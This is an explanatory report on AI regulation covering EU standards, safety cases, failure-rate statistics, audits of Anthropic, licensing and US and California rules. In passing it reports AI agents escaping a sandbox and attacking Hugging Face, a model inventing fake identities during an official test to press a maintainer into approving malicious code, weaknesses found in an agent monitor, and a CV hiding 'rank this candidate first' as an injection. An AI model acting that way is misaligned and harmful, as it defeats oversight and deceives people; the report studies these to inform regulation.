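A *process standard* (management-based) requires a procedure, such as writing a risk plan and testing against it, while a *product standard* (performance-based) requires a result, such as failing less than once in a thousand uses.

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies. For a hiring tool, this would mean, among other things, that an applicant's chances do not depend on whether the CV has one column or two. A process standard might read: "The provider shall identify likely variations in CVs, set a limit on their effect, test the tool against that limit and correct it if it fails." A product standard might read: "When only the layout of a CV changes, the shortlisting decision shall change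 in no more than 1 per cent of cases in the reference test."

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 CVs through the tool in both layouts, and the decision changes for 18 of them. At 1.8 per cent, the tool fails the product standard. It could pass the process standard if the vendor had set its own limit at 2 per cent and recorded a sensible reason.

The European drafts tend to prescribe process. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft of prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify what level is acceptable. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, which calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. An assessor can verify that a provider set a limit and kept to it, but two providers with identical tools could get opposite results if they set different limits.

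To write the product standard, the committee would need several things that do not yet exist for hiring tools. It would need a reference collection of CVs that resembles real applications, and would have to renew it often enough that vendors could not tune their tools to it. It would also need evidence of how a 1 per cent change rate affects applicants, and somebody with the authority to choose 1 per cent over 2. Because a tool that rejected every applicant would pass a consistency test, the standard would need an accuracy requirement as well.

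The statistical test that Levy and Perl propose could estimate the failure rate, but it covers only random disturbances and would miss an applicant who hides the words "rank this candidate first" in white text. Levy and Perl also cite research in which leading language models switched between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5 to 20 per cent of cases after trivial changes of format. If the language model behind the hiring tool is that sensitive, a good score on one set of CVs may be weak evidence of how the tool will handle the next.

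Standards could set numerical limits now for systems whose failures are easy to recognise, such as a face-recognition gate that admits the wrong person, even if these problems remain unsolved for hiring systems.

### Objections to leaving the details to standards bodies

The most serious objection is that private organisations end up deciding questions of rights. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. It argued that because harmonised standards have legal effects, the Commission should make their drafting as open and balanced as the work of its own expert groups. The Commission answered that it reviews every standard before giving it legal force, and that Parliament and the member states can object afterwards. In a decision of 25 November 2026, summarised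 in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration and called the Commission's review meaningful. The Ombudsman also urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

The review guards against a standard that contradicts the law. It is weaker where the law is vague, because the Commission says it cannot interfere with technical content that matches the legal requirements, and almost any limit can match the word "appropriate". The draft risk-management standard lets each provider decide how much risk is acceptable, even for interference with fundamental rights, which an annex covers only as guidance. Touzet and colleagues describe an alternative for advanced AI in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results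 with limits set in advance. The paper leaves those limits to policymakers. Common specifications would be a good place for the EU to set such limits, because the Commission adopts them and, unlike JTC 21, answers to Parliament.

Critics also say that industry dominates the committee, but the figures differ. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns* reports a count by Corporate Europe Observatory in which academics made up 16 per cent of the sampled members and civil society 9 per cent. The European Commission points to a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of JTC 21. Both could be right, depending on who answered the questionnaire and who counts as independent. Outsiders cannot check because the committee's membership list does not show each expert's employer.

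The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly convincing. Companies know how the systems work, and applying the conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. Other interests are also represented. An association for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). But ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year from the EU for standards work on every kind of product, while a large technology company can assign several engineers to AI standards alone. Publishing each expert's employer would let outsiders judge the balance without excluding anyone.

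Reading the standards costs money, too. DIN charges from €90.50 for the 24-page logging draft. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards with a reference in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286. It does not accept it for drafts or minutes, and says that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether the public interest also requires disclosure of minutes and lists of participants. Sales of the documents help pay for writing them, so free access would need other funding. But under the Commission's position, the public gains a right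 to read a standard only after the time for changing it has passed.

Lastly, standards lag behind the technology. JTC 21 took five years to produce its first standard for the Act, and ChatGPT was released in the second year. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which independent experts drafted outside the standards system, took less than a year. Process standards go out of date more slowly than product standards because they don't name specific techniques or scores, but this vagueness also makes them easy to satisfy. The committee could keep the procedures in a long-lived main standard and put the test data and limits in short companion documents that it revises every year. Each revision would need a new review before it gave a presumption of conformity, so the Commission would have to review these documents much faster than it now reviews a whole standard.

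## Proving that a system is safe enough

When neither the law nor a standard sets a limit, someone has to argue that a system is safe, and someone else has to accept or reject the argument. The evidence will often be unclear, so it matters which side has the *burden of proof*, the duty to establish a point or lose on it.

In California, a developer can release a frontier model without proving anything about its safety, so the burden of proof falls on the authorities. The EU's Code of Practice shifts part of that burden to the developer, which must justify a release to the AI Office but chooses the risk limits itself. In *Affirmative Safety* (2024), Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed shifting all of it to the developer. Under *affirmative safety*, a regulator sets the limits, and a company may not develop or deploy a high-risk system until it has shown that the risks stay below them. The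 evidence could cover the system's behaviour, internal workings and training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency preparedness.

In the earlier hypothetical trial, a model raised untrained attackers' success rate by somewhere between about 1 and 13 percentage points, and the legal limit was 5. The true increase could be 3 points or 10, so no one can prove either a violation or compliance from these data. The model therefore stays on sale if the regulator must prove a violation, but stays off the market if the developer must prove compliance.

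Both rules need a figure for *acceptable risk*, the probability and severity of harm that society will tolerate, and engineers cannot discover that figure by testing. Levy and Perl compare it to a speed limit, since whoever sets one implicitly accepts that some accidents will still happen at that speed. The regulator also has to say how sure it wants to be that a system meets the limit, because a five-point ceiling is much harder to meet with 95 per cent confidence than with 80.

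### A small safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Marie Buhl and colleagues set out how to apply this method, already used in offshore oil and other industries, to the most capable AI models. A safety case concerns one particular model, unlike a safety framework, which describes how a company will handle all its models.

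*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer might make that a system is safe enough. The developer might argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that the controls around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that the system is trustworthy and would behave well even though it could do harm. For much more powerful systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

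Suppose a developer argues that its model lacks the ability to materially help a novice make a pathogen. The developer first has to define "novice" and "material help". A novice might be someone with no laboratory training beyond school. Material help might mean that the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks is more than five percentage points higher with the model than with only a search engine. The argument needs five steps.

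| Step | Claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The tasks include the stages at which novices usually fail | Review by biologists who train beginners | The reviewers overlook a stage |
| 2 | The model raises novices' success rate by less than five points | A controlled trial whose whole confidence interval lies below five | Volunteers give up sooner than a determined attacker would |
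| 3 | The testers saw everything the model can do | Tests on a version that does not refuse requests, with the best available tools | Somebody later finds a better way to use the model |
| 4 | Success at harmless tasks predicts success at making a pathogen | Expert judgement | The two call for different skills |
| 5 | The model in use is still the model that the developer tested | Security for the weights, and new tests after each update | A thief retrains a stolen copy |

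Step 4 is the weakest because testers cannot let volunteers make a real pathogen, so they give them harmless tasks that seem to need similar skills. A larger trial would narrow the interval in step 2 but would not strengthen step 4. The conclusion also depends on all five steps. If an assessor is 95 per cent confident in each, and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole argument is 0.95^5, or about 77 per cent.

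If the trial shows a large rise, the developer can instead argue that the model could help a novice, but filters and checks on users stop it from doing so. The developer then needs evidence from skilled people who have tried to get past those controls.

A sound safety case can still miss the main danger. For example, all five steps might hold for novices even though the model gives decisive help to a trained biologist. Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases do not aim to map every route from a hazard to a harm, or to estimate how likely and severe each harm would be. They want developers to do that work first and build the safety case on the results. They also object to treating test scores as measures of risk, because a score shows what a model can do but not who would misuse it or how.

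### Arguments that Anthropic has published

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) made an argument of this kind about the company's own models. They concluded that the risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic released the report, with an internal and an outside review, as practice for possible future duties under its own policy. According to the outside review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the conclusion to cover future models within a stated scope. This means Anthropic doesn't have to write a new argument for every release, but how it defines the scope matters as much as the evidence.

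A written argument lets a critic attack a particular step and the author repair it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, both the original of 11 February and a revision METR received on 3 March. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report from February did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR wrote a second review to cover the changes it expected Anthropic to publish. These exchanges improved the arguments, but no law required Anthropic to convince METR before releasing a model.

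### What a run of clean tests can prove

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests that a system has passed. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 per cent:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n**

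After 10,000 trials without a failure, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the system fails less than about three times in 10,000. The three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

To show that a system fails less than once in a million times, the developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A system that only just meets this target, failing once in a million times on average, has a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. To have a 95 per cent chance, its failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular product, because a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

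A tester can run three million trials on a chatbot fairly cheaply, but nobody could run that many with human volunteers in a laboratory. It is harder to make the trials independent, as the 3/n rule requires. Three million rewordings of the same 100 requests may provide little more evidence than 100 trials, which would put the bound on the failure rate at about 3 per cent. The rule also requires the tester to recognise every failure. If an automated grader detects only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

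Above all, the trials have to resemble real use, and random trials don't resemble use by an adversary. Suppose one request in ten million gets past a model's safeguards every time. Three million random trials would probably miss it. An attacker searches for such a request, and anyone who learns of it can then use it too. The developer can learn almost nothing about that person's success rate from the average over random requests.

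A measured failure rate also stops applying when the setting changes. A rate measured on a chatbot that only writes text does not carry over to the same model once it can send email and run code. Sometimes the system changes its own setting, as OpenAI's agents did when they escaped their sandbox and reached Hugging Face.

### A certificate for a failure rate

Levy and Perl propose a statistical certificate designed to get more information from each test. The tester takes an input that the system handles correctly, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and adds random disturbances such as glare or scratches on the lens. For each altered picture, the tester records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rated most likely. If those scores follow a normal curve, the tester can use the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so during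 the test. The tester repeats this for many pictures, averages the results and adds a margin of error.

The certificate is valid only if the scores follow a normal curve, if necessary after a mathematical transformation. For language models given text with typing errors, they often do not. The certificate applies only to disturbances within the range the authority has specified, and it does not cover attackers, unfamiliar inputs or fairness. The developer needs a new certificate after any material update.

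The method also has trouble with rare failures. On small networks, where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the estimates were off by less than 1 per cent. That is accurate enough to tell a failure rate of 5 per cent from one of 10 per cent, but not to check the target in the proposal's example, a braking system allowed one failure in a billion hours. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far a sample average is likely to be from the true value. With 99 per cent confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 pictures, and a margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10^18.

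Levy and Perl present the braking system as a proof of concept and have not certified a deployed product. Having a public authority set the limit first seems more useful than the statistics, because it stops a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the result.

### Who checks the argument

Developers know their own systems best, but they also have the most to gain from a favourable assessment. Government institutes have no model to sell and can use secret information about weapons that no company should hold. But the US centre depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and official testing is also risky. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious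 code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Private auditors could add capacity. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires an outside evaluation, under SB 315. How much this adds depends on what the evaluator examines. An evaluator who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework would have to pass a weak framework if the developer followed it.

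Two California bills on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, were signed in 2026. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405, as introduced, required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. Enrolment makes an auditor easier to trace but doesn't prove that the auditor is competent.

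Audits also differ greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence a reader should place in one:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
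- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information and has them look at the company as a whole. This is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3 and AAL-4** would leave auditors taking much less on trust. At AAL-4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither level is technically feasible yet.

The proposal covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Some of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But a law that requires "an audit" without specifying how deep it must be encourages companies to buy the shallowest one, and a scale like this would help prevent that.

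Embedded evaluators get closer to a company than most auditors do, because they work inside it with access similar to that of its staff. California's AB 1 also deals with them. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. It lists expertise and independence as requirements, so evaluators should not, for example, hold shares in the company they assess. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's own agents, and found several, according to Bot Mutiny's summary. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

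### METR's second opinion on Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because of concern about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human input. According to Cotra's (2026) paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

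Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that it had not reached a doubling, but that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. METR could also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in that version Anthropic put its central estimate of the speed-up just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

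METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined the rate of progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on internal data and about 15 interviews. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval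 of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

A threshold of two falls inside both ranges, so this benchmark evidence could not prove that Anthropic was above or below it. The result depended on who had the burden of proof, and Anthropic's policy left the company to decide whether it had met the threshold. In August it gave the public the more reassuring reading. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

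METR's correction was modest, but outsiders could hardly have made it from the public report alone. They also cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could not publish the redacted material, but it could tell readers where a redaction mattered. Midway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

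The terms of another review that autumn gave Anthropic even more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

### Can outsiders trust the auditors?

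An auditor that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to assess that developer leniently. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note this conflict for evaluators that sell services to the companies they assess. METR avoids fees and relies on donations, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though developers give it access and let it use their models for free. It is still not fully independent. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

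Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. A stronger remedy would be for a public body to choose each auditor and pay it from a levy on developers. New York already charges large developers for the running costs of its AI office. The auditor would also need a legal right to see the evidence, because a company that controls access can pressure an auditor even if someone else pays it.

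Experts are in short supply, but the shortage may be smaller than it sounds. METR's study took about half a person-year. If eight companies each needed a study of that size for each of the four risks that Brundage and colleagues list, one round would take about 16 person-years. Developers also want to hire the people who can do this work, so keeping them is a bigger problem than the number required.

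Immature tests are a more serious problem, because hiring more auditors does not solve it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies a more mature science than exists. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and good scores may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test. Cotra's criticism carries some weight because she works at METR, which tests AI models. She proposes publishing the evidence so that other researchers can find the mistakes, but companies bring in auditors partly because they do not want to publish it. A regulator could require companies to publish test methods and results by default and to justify each redaction to an official who has seen the original.

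An audit can create false assurance. A customer may read "low risk" as a verdict on everything a company does, when the auditor examined only one danger in one set of models. The finding can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or connects it to new tools. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion and to withdraw the conclusion automatically when one of them no longer holds. This matters most where a certificate protects a developer in court, as SB 813 originally proposed, because the developer could otherwise rely on a certificate for a model it has since changed.

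## Licences, release approval and emergency powers

As written, US law lets a developer release a frontier model without permission once it has published its safety plan and filed its reports. *Licensing* forbids an activity until a public authority permits it, so a licensing rule would require developers to get approval before release. Lawmakers can also choose lighter or stricter instruments.

| Instrument | What the developer must do | If the authority does nothing | Example |
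| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration | Put its name, and perhaps its models, on an official list | It may go ahead once registered | Disclosure statements under New York's RAISE Act (law, from January 2027) |
| Notification | Tell the authority about a particular model or event | It may go ahead | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk threshold (law) |
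| Access before release | Let the authority test a model for a set time | It may go ahead when the time is up | US Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) |
| Approval of a model | Get consent for each model before release | It must wait | MONITOR Act (federal bill) |
| Licence for a developer | Hold a permit to train or release such models at all | It must wait | OpenAI's suggestion of 2023 |
| Cap on an activity | Keep the activity below a set amount | It may continue up to the limit | California SB 27 (bill) |
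| Order to stop | Halt training, use or release when told to | It may carry on until an order arrives | California AB 1 (bill) |

If an agency has too few staff to review models, developers can still release them all under a notification rule, but must hold them all back under an approval rule. The instruments lower in the table give the authority more control, but they do not always place a greater burden on developers. For example, developers must spend time and money on a licence even in a year when nothing goes wrong, whereas a power to order a stop affects them only in an emergency.

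### Proposals from 2023 and 2024

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI projects above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. One test he suggested was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Two years later he told another Senate hearing that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

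Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made a more detailed case in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from doing harm, and that models spread so quickly through theft, copying and open release that it may be impossible to recall one by the time harm occurs. They wanted government and outside experts to write safety standards, and developers to register and report so that officials could see what they were building. An agency would enforce the standards, possibly by licensing the release of frontier models or even their training. They also warned that such rules could entrench the biggest companies.

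California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, did not require developers to get a licence. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", stopping the training run and every copy or modified version under its control. The developer also had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer judged that risk without needing official approval, but the attorney general could challenge its judgement in court.

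Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it would curtail innovation, according to CalMatters. He also objected that it regulated large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Wiener replied that the veto left the companies building this technology with no binding restrictions from US policymakers. Newsom's objection about risky settings is a good argument for regulating hiring tools by use. It is a weaker argument against a shutdown duty, because a model in training has no users yet and only its developer can stop the training run.

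### China's filing system

China has had something close to model approval since 15 August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice this covers most public chatbots. Although the process is officially called "filing", officials examine the service, and the company waits for them to accept the filing before a full public launch. Baidu showed its Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on 31 August.

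A technical document of February 2024 specifies what the company must test. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a random sample of 1,000. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. To stop companies from passing with a model that refuses everything, a third bank contains questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of them.

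By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, so an approval system can handle many models, at least when the tests are this simple. Chinese developers also kept producing strong models under this system. But the rules are poor evidence that licensing prevents catastrophes. The listed risks are mostly about content, starting with breaches of "core socialist values", and a 90 per cent pass mark would make no sense in a test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. Opponents of licensing can cite the "core socialist values" requirement too, because a regulator that can withhold approval for safety reasons can also withhold it for political ones.

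### From a restricted release to federal control

The first restriction on a frontier model in 2026 came from its developer. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own, to only a handful of partners through its Project Glasswing cybersecurity programme. The partners could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic chose the partners, and no law required it to hold the model back or to choose fairly.

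President Trump was due to sign an executive order on such models in late May but cancelled after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and his former AI adviser David Sacks. He said he did not want a "blocker" on the US lead over China. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the version Trump signed on 2 June as nearly identical, except that it cut the government's review period from up to 90 days to 30.

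Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

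Thirty days leaves little time for a review. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would have fitted into the original 90 days but not into 30, although its question was different and probably takes longer to answer than a hacking test. Still, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the order's possible gaps include a review too short to identify the risks, developers who decline to take part, and criteria that cover too few models. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would itself attract attackers.

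Critics disagreed about whether the order was too weak or too strong. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order was not really voluntary and warned that officials could use such open-ended orders to control other aspects of AI, including content.

Events soon gave Thierer some support. Also in June, the administration used an export-control directive to restrict Anthropic's models. By 9 July, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Export-control law allows the government to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals. A company with customers and staff from many countries may find it hard to keep a model running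 under such a requirement, so export controls can have the same effect as an order to suspend the model.

Within weeks, the administration also asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and organisations could use new frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that the White House approved releases. Later in July, Hess still considered it an open question whether the review was voluntary (*White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026)).

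The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). On 29 September it announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president presented both as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX later agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

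*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system, and notes that the public does not know which models it covers or whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. The label is not exact, because a company can decline the review without breaking any published rule. But the government has already suspended one company's model, so the others have reason to comply even without an explicit threat.

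A statutory licence would normally come with published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Outsiders can see none of these in the federal arrangement. The order's ban on mandatory licensing therefore protects developers less than it seems to. Anyone who fears arbitrary control of AI has more reason to object to an unpublished framework than to a published licence. However, a licence would still make refusals routine, and officials could misuse it too.

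### Bills in Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None is law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing ideas of 2023, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and hold developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its emergency halting power would start almost immediately, and most of its other measures would start after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding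 federal safety standards. In September, Senate negotiators had also drafted a bill that would have created a duty of care, allowed unsafe models to be blocked and overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, also includes a shutdown duty. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced it on 23 July. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

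A power to stop a model is useful only if somebody knows when to use it, so it requires monitoring and prompt incident reports. OpenAI noticed irregularities in May 2026, but its agents were still able to attack Hugging Face in July.

### California's November report and December bills

California, whose SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure, began moving towards direct control on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents recommendations from a state agency that consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Under these recommendations, the state rather than the companies would set baseline safety standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an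 emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

These recommendations are not binding. On 7 December, with the support of the state's attorney general, legislators introduced two bills that would put many of them into law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1, the ASSURE Act, and state senator Josh Becker wrote SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act.

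| | SB 53 (law) | AB 1 (bill) | SB 27 (bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 | More than 10^25 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers spending over $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development | Developers spending over $1 billion a year on it |
| Before internal use | Nothing to complete first | An assessment of catastrophic risk | A waiting period before the model can help with AI research |
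| Outside checks | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside large developers | Independent verification of computing reports, from October 2028 |
| Main power of the state | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Orders to suspend training, use or release | Limits on computing power used for AI research |

AB 1 would fill two gaps in SB 53. Its spending test would cover well-funded laboratories that have no sales and so fall outside a revenue test. It would also widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those of the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026).

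Under AB 1, the state would assign the embedded evaluators, so a developer could not pick a lenient one. The developer would make its own risk assessment and could then go ahead without a licence, unless the Office of Emergency Services ordered it to stop. Such an order could suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) explains. The office could also order a developer to disclose information about an incident.

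A short emergency suspension can be justified on weak evidence. In a made-up case, officials see a 1 per cent chance that a model will cause $10 billion in damage, so a suspension that prevents it has an expected benefit of $100 million. If the suspension costs the model's customers $40 million a day, it is worth ordering for two days but not for three, unless new evidence raises the probability. This favours letting officials act quickly on weak evidence, with orders that expire after a few days unless a court or an independent panel extends them. In a real emergency the figures would be guesses, and a hospital that relies on the model might suffer harm that can't be measured in dollars.

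### A cap on AI research

SB 27 is the first of these California measures to target the speed of AI development. Its sponsor argues that the race to build powerful systems is outpacing the safeguards. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains two limits that would apply from 1 April 2027. The first caps the share of computing power that a very large developer may use for frontier AI research and development. The second is a waiting period after each change to a model's weights, during which the company may test the model, sell access to it and use it for safety work, but may not use it to automate frontier AI research. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank. From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or set a minimum amount of computing for safety.

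The effect of capping the percentage of a company's computing power that goes to research depends on how much computing power it can sell to customers. Under a 40 per cent cap, a developer that uses 60 units for research and 40 for customers could move 20 units to customers if there were enough demand, which would cut research by a third, to 40 units. If customers wanted no more than 40 units, it could use only about 27 for research, because 27 is 40 per cent of 67. But if it doubled its total to 200 units and found customers for 120 of them, it could use 80 for research, more than before the cap. The rule would slow research sharply at first and then less as the company grew, unless officials tightened it.

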